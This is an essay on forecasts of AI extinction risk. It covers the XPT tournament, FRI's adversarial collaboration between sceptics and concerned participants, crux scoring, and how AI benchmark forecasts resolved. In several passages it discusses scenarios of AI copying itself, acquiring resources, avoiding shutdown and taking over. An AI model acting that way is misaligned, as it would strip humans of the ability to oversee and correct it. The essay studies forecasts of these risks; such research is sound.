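One badly mistaken person can have a huge influence on the arithmetic mean of a group's probabilities. A commenter under *Average probabilities, not log odds* described ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which would make cheap tickets seem worth buying. Someone else replied that something like a trimmed median would be far better when the true probability is fairly well known and a few people are completely wrong.

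The XPT's individual forecasts have the same problem. A single AI expert who answers 99% adds 3.4 percentage points to the mean of 29 experts, which is more than their 3% median. People can dismiss an outlying estimate of lottery odds because they can calculate the odds themselves. Nobody can calculate the odds for AI, so leaving out the most worried expert means deciding in advance that the expert is wrong.

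Many decisions don't require a combined forecast. If a safety measure is worthwhile whenever the risk of extinction is above 0.1%, averaging the two groups' medians wouldn't change the decision, because both are above that threshold. If the measure is worthwhile only above 1.3%, the decision depends on how they are averaged, because the arithmetic mean is above that threshold and the geometric mean of odds is below it.

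The two groups had similar spending priorities even though they disagreed about the probabilities. Both gave AI the largest share of the extra $10,000 and of the 100 new researchers, according to Hadshar. The experts also put AI first when dividing the hypothetical $50 billion. Superforecasters did the same before the tournament, but in the closing survey they ranked AI second, behind nuclear weapons.

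Superforecasters preferred to give extra money to AI even though they thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely to cause a catastrophe. Hadshar suggests they saw AI as underfunded compared with what the world already spends on other risks. The $50 billion question removed all existing spending, and AI's percentage share was smallest on that question in both groups and both surveys.

A funder with a little extra money could act on this agreement without deciding which group is right. The agreement wouldn't help a government decide whether to delay AI by a year, because the delay would have large downsides and the government would need to know how much risk it would remove. The participants had also volunteered for a tournament about existential risk, and people less interested in the subject might divide the money differently.

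### A cost-benefit analysis with both sets of forecasts

Clancy faced both kinds of decision when he asked whether faster scientific progress is good for humanity. Faster science raises incomes and improves health, but it may also bring forward a period in which small groups can engineer deadly pathogens. His model compares the world as it is with one in which science pauses for a year, which delays both the benefits and the danger. He used the XPT's forecasts of biological risks and kept the two groups' forecasts separate.

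Leaving extinction aside, science does more good than harm in the model unless engineered pathogens raise everyone's yearly risk of death by more than about 0.13% to 0.15%. Clancy estimated that the superforecasters' answers imply an increase of 0.0021%, and the experts' 0.0385%. The experts' figure is 18 times the superforecasters', but both are well below the threshold, so the conclusion is the same whichever group's forecasts are used.

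Which group's forecast is used matters a great deal once the model includes extinction. The superforecasters' answers imply a yearly extinction risk of 0.00016% during the dangerous period, and the experts' imply 0.02286%, about 143 times as much. Clancy calculated how valuable the more distant future would have to be for a pause to be worthwhile, measured in years of the whole world's current wellbeing. The answer is between about 19,000 and 91,000 years with the superforecasters' figure, depending on how the model treats health, and between 95 and 472 years with the experts'.

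The average of the two extinction risks depends heavily on how it is calculated. The arithmetic mean is 0.0115% a year, and the geometric mean of odds is 0.0019%. In this range, the required value of the future is roughly inversely proportional to the risk, so the choice of average changes the required value by a factor of about six. The experts' figure also comes from only 14 biosecurity specialists.

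Clancy kept the two possibilities apart instead. He gave the experts a one-in-four chance of being right. Assuming they are right, he gave even odds that future scientific discoveries still affect when the danger begins, and even odds that faster science wouldn't help end the danger sooner. Multiplying these gives about a 6% chance that faster science isn't worth the extinction risk.

He was reluctant to calculate a final expected value from this because he distrusts models that go so far beyond historical experience. He recommended treating faster science and protection against catastrophe as separate goals, and thought the superforecasters' extinction figures were too small to determine decisions.

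That last step is hard to reconcile with giving the experts a one in four chance of being right. Weighting the two groups' extinction risks by his odds gives 0.0058% a year, about 36 times the superforecasters' figure. The experts' forecast accounts for 98% of that total. Someone can therefore be fairly confident in the superforecasters' forecast and still have to plan mainly for the possibility that it is wrong.

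## Why months of argument changed few forecasts

Before anyone had discussed the questions, the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.5% and the median AI expert put it at 6%. Both medians had fallen by the end of the tournament.

| Extinction from AI by 2100 | First forecasts | Final forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
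| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Experts' median divided by superforecasters' | 12 | 7.9 |

The gap in percentage points more than halved, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'. On a logarithmic scale, the gap shrank by only about a sixth during the debate. The superforecasters also moved away from the experts. The gap in points shrank because both medians fell, and the experts' median, which started higher, fell by more points. If everyone had halved their forecast after reading the same reassuring news story, the gap in points would also have halved, even though neither group had persuaded the other.

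In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said the narrowing was statistically significant if the forecasts were independent, but he didn't put much weight on it. People who have argued in the same team for months don't give independent forecasts. He also thought the experts might have become less worried because of the news, since more people were starting to pay attention to AI safety. The disagreement narrowed somewhat on extinction by 2050 and extinction from any cause, but very little on the short-run questions.

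Avital Morris, who co-wrote FRI's post on its plans for future research, reports that the organisers had expected argument to eventually bring participants to similar probabilities.

### Why lasting disagreement is a puzzle

In 1976, the economist Robert Aumann proved that two rational people with a common prior can't "agree to disagree." Having a common prior means that they would give every event the same probability if they had the same information. Each then learns something privately and updates. If their new probabilities for an event are common knowledge (each knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end), the two numbers must be equal.

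For example, a box is equally likely to contain two red balls and one blue or two blue balls and one red. Maria draws a ball, looks at it and puts it back, and then Tom does the same. Maria sees red, so she thinks there is a two in three chance that the box is mostly red. Tom sees blue, so he thinks the chance is one in three. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw without being told. The red draw and the blue draw cancel out, so both of them move to 50%.

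The XPT's participants read one another's reasons as well as their forecasts for months, and FRI paid them to be persuasive. If they had been like Maria and Tom, the superforecasters would have taken the experts' 6% as evidence that the experts had seen something alarming, and the experts would have found the superforecasters' 0.5% reassuring.

The most obvious difference is that the participants didn't share a prior. Suppose Maria had begun 90% sure that the box was mostly red and Tom had begun at 10%. After their draws, she would be at 95% and he at 5%. After exchanging numbers and working out what the other saw, they would return to 90% and 10%, with identical evidence and no reason to move further. The XPT's participants probably had different priors too, since the people who worried most about AI also tended to worry most about pathogens and nuclear war.

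The theorem also requires each person to be sure that the other is reasoning correctly. A superforecaster who thinks an expert has copied a number from Toby Ord's book learns nothing from that number. Such doubts were sometimes reasonable, because some participants contradicted themselves in their forecasts.

Finally, the people in Aumann's theorem immediately see everything that follows from what they know. Much of the argument about AI is between people who know the same facts but disagree about what follows from them, such as whether a system that learns from rewards would resist being switched off.

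### Too little time on AI

A simpler explanation is that participants didn't spend long enough on the subject. The minimum commitment was 36 to 48 hours. Each person had to concentrate on at least 15 questions, which left about three hours per question at most, including time spent reading other people's comments. Anyone who attempted all 59 had less than an hour for each. But more hours in the same format might not have helped if McCluskey was right that the debates soon stopped producing anything new.

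Karger thought the format might have been partly to blame. Participants argued on an online platform, FRI didn't require video calls, and nobody had the job of noticing when two people were stuck and helping them find out why. On some questions, he saw people change their forecasts after someone pointed out a key fact they had missed. But arguments about whether to trust Ord's estimate continued without settling the disagreement.

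The following year, FRI tried a longer and better organised debate about AI alone. This should have brought the two sides closer if time and format were the main problems.

### Looking for confirming evidence

In their 2025 journal article, Karger and colleagues argue that few forecasts changed because people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, which they do more freely when nobody will soon check their forecasts. A mistake about 2100 carries little risk of embarrassment, unlike one about 2024. As evidence, they point to the strong believers in AI risk, whose forecasts were extreme only over the long range, where they also overestimated other people's forecasts.

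But people who never distort the evidence can produce the same pattern. Suppose one forecaster thinks AI has a 0.05% chance of causing extinction each year, and another thinks it has a 0.005% chance. Their forecasts look much alike over two years, at 0.1% and 0.01%, but over 78 years they are 3.8% and 0.39%. The gap grows because the small yearly difference adds up, not because either person has become less careful.

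The result also depends on how one measures extremity. In ratios, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction from AI was further from the superforecasters' for 2030 (200 times as high) than for 2100 (eight times as high).

The overestimates of other people's forecasts are even weaker evidence for this explanation. FRI paid participants for predicting those forecasts accurately and could check the answers almost immediately. If people are biased mainly when nobody can check their answers, they should have done well here. A more natural explanation is that people assume others think as they do. An AI expert whose colleagues are all worried may also be honestly mistaken about what experts in general believe.

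The explanation should apply to sceptics too, since a person who expects nothing to happen by 2100 is equally safe from embarrassment. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its 2023 study argued that the pressures are unequal, because AI safety researchers may be among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster loses little by admitting that the risk is 2% rather than 0.1%. This is a reason to suspect the worried side of bias, but it doesn't show how much bias there was. Superforecasters also have reputations to protect, which they earned by not being carried away by dramatic stories.

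### A second attempt with 22 people

In April and May 2023, FRI ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report the study in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They chose 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical of the risk. The sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and written good rationales. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them.

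The organisers addressed most of the complaints about the XPT. They gave the sceptics a reading list and arranged question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. Moderators sat in on about 35 of these calls. Over the eight weeks, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31, so Karger's later figure of 50 to 100 hours fits the sceptics better.

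The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, mean | 0.54% | 0.46% |
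| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, mean | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Even the small change in the concerned group's forecasts had little to do with the sceptics. Six of the group's members lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they were reacting to how seriously governments and the public had begun to take AI after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, one now thought it more likely that AI would take over without causing an existential catastrophe, and one gave no reason. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them, not counting one who had made a typing error.

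The two sides seem to have understood each other fairly well. In a closing survey, participants listed the three best arguments for each side, and the two groups' lists mostly matched. Both groups wrote that the sceptics thought killing everyone was hard, that extinction required many things to go wrong, and that the case for worrying was mostly theoretical. Both wrote that the concerned group thought progress was fast, that controlling advanced AI was technically difficult, and that competition would make companies careless.

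Concerned participants argued that *survival* requires many things to go right. A reader of FRI's summary noticed that the sceptics left this out when they described the concerned participants' views. The sceptics could apparently repeat most of the other side's reasons without describing the assumption that made those reasons seem so strong. Three of the 11 concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and some people on both sides felt misunderstood.

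Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against poor engagement as an explanation for the disagreement "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems about right, because although the study makes it hard to believe that a few more weeks of discussion would have resolved the disagreement, FRI had chosen people who disagreed strongly.

### Scoring a crux

The organisers also wanted to know whether the two sides disagreed about the next few years, because if they did, events might settle the argument by 2030. They asked participants to look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view on a larger question. Participants and staff proposed about 250, and FRI turned the most promising into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts. Participants spent about an hour each on four more detailed questions.

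For each possible crux *C*, participants gave the chance that it would happen and the chance of an existential catastrophe *U* if it did. FRI worked out the chance of *U* if *C* didn't happen, because a consistent forecaster's answers must satisfy

P(*U*) = P(*C*) × P(*U* | *C*) + (1 − P(*C*)) × P(*U* | not *C*)

In Rosenberg and colleagues' example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, she would raise her estimate to 28%, so she must lower her estimate to 15.7% if it doesn't.

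A crux's "value of information" measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. An event that would change someone's mind completely scores poorly if they are almost sure it won't happen. The study's figures match a standard measure of uncertainty called entropy:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₁₀ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₁₀ (1 − *p*)

Alice's uncertainty is now *H*(0.20) = 0.2173. After she learns the answer to the question, it will be *H*(0.28) = 0.2575 with probability 35% or *H*(0.157) = 0.1887 with probability 65%, which averages 0.2128. The question therefore reduces her expected uncertainty by 0.0045, about 2% of the reduction she would get from learning whether the catastrophe will happen. That was a good score in this study. When each person could choose their own question, the best one scored about 5% for the median concerned participant and about 10% for the median sceptic.

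A second score, the "value of discrimination", measures how much closer two people expect their forecasts to be once they know the answer. The crux that did best was whether ARC Evals or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. ARC Evals, now called METR, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The following forecasts come from a typical pair, a sceptic (alias Blake) and a concerned participant (alias Yael).

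| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2100, now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | – |
| Catastrophe, if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Catastrophe, if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The expected gap depends on how likely the finding is, and Blake and Yael disagree about that. FRI combined their forecasts using the geometric mean of odds, which gives a probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points.

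The question therefore closes 1.2 points of a gap of almost 23. That figure is the study's conversion of a 5.35% reduction on its logarithmic scale.

Even that small reduction depends on using the combined 22.2%. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, so she doesn't expect the answer to bring them any closer. With Blake's 15%, it falls to 20.9. Almost all of the expected narrowing comes from the chance that Yael is wrong about what testers will find, in which case she would become less worried, since Blake's forecast would barely change whatever they found.

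If testers didn't find these abilities, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall from 25% to about 23%. If they did, the median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, but the sceptics gave only a 1% chance that testers would find them. The question was still the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, counting both its quick and detailed versions, and no other crux was best for more than seven.

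### Why the cruxes did so little

Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that different expectations for the years before 2030 don't explain most of the disagreement about 2100. Several popular topics didn't matter to the median person on either side. These included whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require companies to test AI systems before releasing them.

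Participants sometimes agreed that an event would matter but disagreed about whether it would raise or lower the risk. The organisers asked about the chance of economic growth above 15% in a single year by 2070. The median concerned participant put it at 43%, and the median sceptic at 2%. Ten of the 22 participants said that such growth would make an existential catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw explosive growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, others as a sign that people had managed to control powerful AI. Both groups were divided on this, so the two sides might not agree about what the growth meant even if it happened.

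The sceptics' low starting forecasts also limited how far they could expect to move. Someone at 0.1% can't assign more than a 10% chance to finding evidence by 2030 that would raise their forecast to 1%, because the average of their possible future forecasts has to equal their current one. The small scores therefore show only that the sceptics didn't expect to see strong evidence, not that they would ignore it.

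The 5% figure is also for a single question. FRI never asked what people would believe if several cruxes turned out the same way, and several together could close much more of the gap than any one of them. But the results would probably be related. If testers found that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, for instance, people would be less surprised to learn that AI could also write better AI software by itself, so the effects of separate cruxes can't simply be added together.

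The conditional forecasts were unreliable. In one question, the concerned group forecast the chance of existential catastrophe if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two events before 2030. Their median was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, well above their usual figure, and 17% when they spent an hour, below their usual figure. The median may have fallen because some participants decided that early disasters would frighten governments into acting. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

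People may also be poor judges of what will change their minds. The concerned participants mostly didn't expect new AI policies to affect their forecasts much, yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the study because of political attention to AI.

### Other harms and longer periods

The two sides were much closer when FRI asked about a wider range of harms over a longer period. A participant suggested a survey on whether AI would cause at least one of three outcomes: human extinction, the world's population falling by at least half, or average human wellbeing falling below 4 out of 10. The survey included harm from people misusing AI as well as from AI acting against human wishes.

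| At least one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| From 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| From 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to about 40%, not 30%, because the medians for separate periods don't have to sum to the median for the whole. On either figure, the typical sceptic thought there was a substantial chance that AI would eventually do great harm. The concerned group expected nearly all of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics expected most of it after 2100.

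The broader definition greatly narrows the gap between the groups, even without the extra centuries. The concerned group's median forecast was 167 times the sceptics' for an existential catastrophe by 2100, but less than five times theirs for any of the bad outcomes by that date. Sceptics thought it more likely than the concerned group did that people would misuse AI in a way that caused a collapse in wellbeing (4% against 2%).

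The two groups still disagreed about mass death. The concerned group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the sceptics gave 1%. So the sceptics' low forecasts for an existential catastrophe didn't come only from expecting a few people to survive in remote places. The largest gap was over whether AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100 without anyone directing it to, which the median concerned participant put at 12% and the median sceptic at 0.02%.

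The survey also asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three sceptics answering "never". Yet both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics expected a longer delay because they thought many important tasks would still need people, robots would lag behind software, and societies might decide not to use the most powerful systems. Their median estimate of the chance that people would build powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely was 20%, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

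The agreement about the next thousand years shows that the sceptics did not consider AI harmless. It is weaker evidence that the two sides share a view of AI. A sceptic who gives 20% to a disaster between 2200 and 3023 may mostly be admitting that nobody can know much about the year 2700. The two totals may also refer to quite different futures, since much of the 40% may be extinction in this century and much of the 30% may be later misery.

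### Different starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues finally attribute the disagreement to different views of how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments about the future. The concerned group started from what happened to other animals when a more intelligent species arrived, such as the large mammals that died out after humans reached their continents. Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but the sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone, while the concerned group thought it was that people would survive alongside something much smarter than themselves.

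A concerned participant with the alias Teshi explained how these starting points affect the arithmetic. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned participants do the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive. If someone has no idea about any of the items and gives each 50%, a list of five things that must go wrong yields a 3% chance of extinction (0.5⁵). A list of five things that must go right yields a 3% chance of *survival*, and so a 97% chance of extinction. Learning more about one item won't do much to bring the two sides together, because they disagree about which list to write.

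This explanation is less well tested than the others. The researchers based it on their reading of the discussions and didn't measure anyone's general outlook. One reader of FRI's summary pointed out that nobody knows whether the concerned group trusts long theoretical arguments on other subjects or only on AI. Another thought the difference might come from the positions the two sides were defending. A sceptic can point to a historical record in which nothing like this has happened, while someone predicting a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen. In the XPT, people who worried more about AI also tended to worry more about unrelated dangers. This supports a general difference in outlook but doesn't show where that difference comes from.

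The strongest evidence from the 2023 study concerns whom people trust. For each group, the most informative question about the years before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's question was whether at least three of five named researchers working on making AI do what people want would halve their estimates of the risk. If they did, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall from 25% to 6%, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't change their forecasts at all. The sceptics' question was whether, by 2030, the median XPT superforecaster would put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more. If that happened, the median sceptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1%, while the median concerned participant's would rise only from 25% to 28%.

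Participants probably thought that if people whose reasoning they trusted had changed their minds, there must be good new evidence. The authors doubt that participants meant they would simply copy their peers. Maria and Tom could agree because each treated the other's number as a sign of what the other had seen. Most of the sceptics didn't treat the researchers' numbers that way. One sceptic, under the alias Gus, explained that the researchers "seem to think very differently to me".

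## How the AI forecasts that have come due turned out

In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute scored the 38 XPT questions that had resolved by mid-2025. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate when FRI scored the experts on questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, about the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles. This difference could easily be due to chance.

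Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the third percentile of participants. Effort may explain some of the difference, because XPT participants had months to read and argue.

The tie between superforecasters and experts is weak evidence that the two groups forecast equally well. Little changed on many of the questions, and forecasters who all expected little change got similar Brier scores. The lack of change also explains why individuals failed to beat the two simple formulas. The AI questions separated the groups better because a lot happened in AI.

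### Four AI questions

Participants disagreed less about AI's near future than about its dangers, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, but the AI experts generally expected new capabilities somewhat sooner. Their forecasts were more accurate on the four AI results that FRI highlights. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
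|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH by the end of 2024 | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU by the end of 2024 | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY by the end of 2024 | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The first three are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that researchers use to compare AI systems:

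- MATH consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and the system has to produce the answer itself instead of picking one from a list.
- MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, from high school to postgraduate level.
- QuALITY tests reading, with multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long.

The Olympiad is an annual contest for the world's best high school mathematicians, who get six problems over two days. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six, enough for a gold medal.

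For the benchmarks, participants gave a range of possible scores. FRI's percentages are presumably the chance each group gave of a score at least as high as the real one, since the chance of any exact score is tiny. Over many questions, a well-calibrated forecaster's percentages should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, not clustered near 100. The real score should land in the top tenth of her expected range one time in ten, and in the top half one time in two. Open Philanthropy had earlier applied this test to Metaculus's AI forecasts and found no evidence that they were too low or too high overall.

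On the three benchmarks, the experts' percentages were all below 44%, and the superforecasters' were all below 21%. If the questions were independent, a well-calibrated group would do as badly as the experts about 8% of the time (0.435³) and as badly as the superforecasters less than 1% of the time (0.201³). But the questions weren't independent, because one better language model can raise all three scores. If a single surprise explains all three results, the chances are closer to 44% and 20%. The experts' forecasts were a little low but respectable. The superforecasters' were worse, though we can't tell how much worse from three related questions.

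The Olympiad forecasts of 2.3% and 8.6% look worse, with Brier scores of 1.91 and 1.67, when someone who always answers 50% gets 0.5. But FRI asked in which year AI would win a gold medal, and it could score that question in 2025 only because AI had already won one. If AI had been slower than everyone expected, the question would still be open. On questions like this, underestimates of AI progress show up before overestimates, so a list of early results makes forecasters look more pessimistic about progress than they were. The three benchmark questions don't have this problem because they had a fixed date.

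### Why the superforecasters were lower

Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist who had been commissioning forecasts of AI benchmarks since 2021, examined the MATH forecasts in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), before they resolved. In July 2022, while the XPT was running, Google's Minerva raised the best score on MATH from 7% to 50%. In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters had given a 5% chance that the best score would be above 55% by the end of 2024. The best score reached 69.6% by June 2023.

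The superforecasters raised their forecasts after the first stage. The AI experts' forecasts had been much higher from the start, and their final median was 80%. Steinhardt suggests that some of the experts may have heard about Minerva in time. That is a real advantage, but a superforecaster can catch up by reading the same news about the field.

One XPT participant commented under Steinhardt's post that he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he already knew GPT-4's score and thought it would be wrong to use information he had promised to keep secret. OpenAI didn't release GPT-4 until March 2023. The group's forecast therefore didn't include one of the people best informed about the question.

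Steinhardt also found that the AI experts were overconfident. Their ranges were narrower than the superforecasters', although their medians were closer to what Metaculus expected a year later. He blamed a lack of practice, since most new forecasters underestimate how wide a range must be to contain the answer 95% of the time.

### The price of computation

Superforecasters made similar mistakes about how much AI developers would spend and what results they would get. Their median forecast for the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Using an estimate by Epoch, Hadshar found that a training run had already cost more than that by mid-2023.

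The teams justified low forecasts by arguing that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that big companies were cutting costs, and that recent growth couldn't last. Many participants estimated the current cost and applied a modest multiplier. At their 8.4-year doubling time, the largest training run would cost only about $300 million in 2050. People with higher forecasts tended to start from what a large company or a national megaproject could spend.

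On this question, discussion made the experts' forecasts less accurate. The experts started with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters and then lowered them, while the superforecasters raised theirs only slightly. On the MATH question, the less accurate group had instead moved towards the more accurate one. Participants couldn't tell in advance whether discussion was making their forecasts more or less accurate.

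The forecasts of hardware prices were less accurate. The superforecasters' median for 2024 was 7 × 10¹⁷ calculations per dollar. Epoch estimated that the best chips already provided about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ by 2023, six times as many and outside the superforecasters' 90% range. Cotra's forecast of 3.8 × 10¹⁸ for 2025 was only slightly too low.

Part of the sixfold gap exists because FRI asked about the retail price of a widely used processor, which leaves out bulk discounts and some improvements specific to machine learning. Hadshar also found that some participants had used old data, and so predicted that computation in the future would cost more than it already did when they made their forecasts.

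Experts of all kinds tended to be closer to Cotra's estimates of these inputs than the superforecasters were, by around a factor of ten. Only five or six of the experts specialized in AI, so this is weak evidence of what people who build AI think.

### Too much optimism about climate technology

The forecasters underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in two climate technologies, so their low AI forecasts can't be explained by a tendency to underestimate every technology.

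| Result in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ that machines captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The errors in the AI benchmark forecasts look small compared with those for carbon capture, where the superforecasters' forecast was 32 times too high and the experts' was 60 times too high.

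These results count against a general pessimism about technology, but superforecasters did expect less progress than experts in both fields. That made them less accurate on AI and more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, which may partly explain why the groups tied overall. To decide which group to trust about a new technology, a person would first have to know whether it will develop like language models or like carbon capture.

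Carbon capture requires somebody to build large plants, while a better AI model can raise a benchmark score as soon as its developer tests it. A disaster caused by AI might depend on both kinds of progress. Several of the sceptic's twelve steps to extinction, such as robots and cheap energy, seem to require physical construction, as carbon capture does.

### A biology test

Forecasts were further off in a separate FRI study of biological risk, published in July 2025. FRI asked superforecasters and experts in biology and biosecurity when an AI system would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but later testing indicated that a model had already done it in early 2025.

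The experts' knowledge of biology gave them no advantage because the question was mainly about how fast AI was improving. Neither group expected it to improve that quickly, and their forecasts of when AI would reach this score were wrong by at least five years. A high score on the test doesn't, however, show that a beginner could use the model to make a dangerous virus.

### People who expected fast progress

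Forecasters who follow AI closely did better in a survey about 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 people, most of whom found the survey through the newsletter and social media posts of AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Half expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that this would have extremely bad results, such as human extinction. If enthusiasm or fear makes people overestimate what AI will soon do, these respondents' forecasts should have been too high.

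| At the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (a human expert's baseline is 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, extremely hard maths problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
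| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the seven forecasts were too high. Respondents overestimated the SWE-bench score because they thought companies would work hard to raise a score they advertised, and that scores usually climb quickly once past the middle of the scale. Epoch considers those arguments sound and suspects the miss may be partly bad luck. The forecast of public concern was about three times too high. Some respondents expected job losses and safety fears to get far more attention than they did.

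The survey gave people an out-of-date revenue figure of $4.7 billion. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but the forecast would have been too low even with that correction. Many people expected revenue to double or triple within a year. Tripling from $6.4 billion would have brought it to $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold.

Respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear danger from "medium" to "high", which it did. Many had doubted that a model could give much help to someone with only basic training, which is similar to the mistake in FRI's biology study. They gave higher chances that OpenAI would raise its ratings for hacking (60%) and for models acting autonomously (65%), and it raised both. These results depend on OpenAI's judgement of its own products, so they are weaker evidence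 than a benchmark score.

People who expected AI to change the world soon did not overestimate progress on benchmarks. They were much less reliable about how the rest of the world would respond, overestimating in some cases and underestimating in others. Epoch points out that they had less data on those questions. Long-term forecasts of catastrophe depend on both kinds of judgement.

### A Millennium Prize problem

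In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. One was solved in the next 25 years.

FRI asked when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the others in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025. The panel has 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations, who answer new questions every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). FRI puts the same questions to about 60 superforecasters and around 1,000 members of the public. Some of these superforecasters come from the original IARPA tournament, according to FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

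The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports panellists' answers to the mathematics question from August and September 2025. The median expert put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The most optimistic tenth of experts gave at least 44.5% for 2027, and the least optimistic quarter gave 3% or less. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers to the experts.

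Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

Other forecasters had been even further off. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would first solve a problem of this kind in about 2054. On Metaculus (2024), the median forecast of 14 people in early 2025 was December 2033. That question was stricter, because the AI had to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal had to publish its proof.

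The LEAP panellists' reasons show where the doubters went wrong. Many started from the base rate of one solution in 25 years. Some thought the problems required deep new concepts and that language models could only recombine known techniques. One mathematician pointed out that an Olympiad problem takes a gifted teenager an afternoon, while a Millennium problem can take a whole career. The optimists mostly relied on the rapid progress in AI mathematics and a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems. Many doubters ignored the statement or dismissed it as corporate talk. In June, the Clay Institute's president had said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

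The doubters' base rate described people working without AI, so it was least useful for judging what AI would change. The same objection applies to base rates for extinction, but it doesn't show that extinction risk is high.

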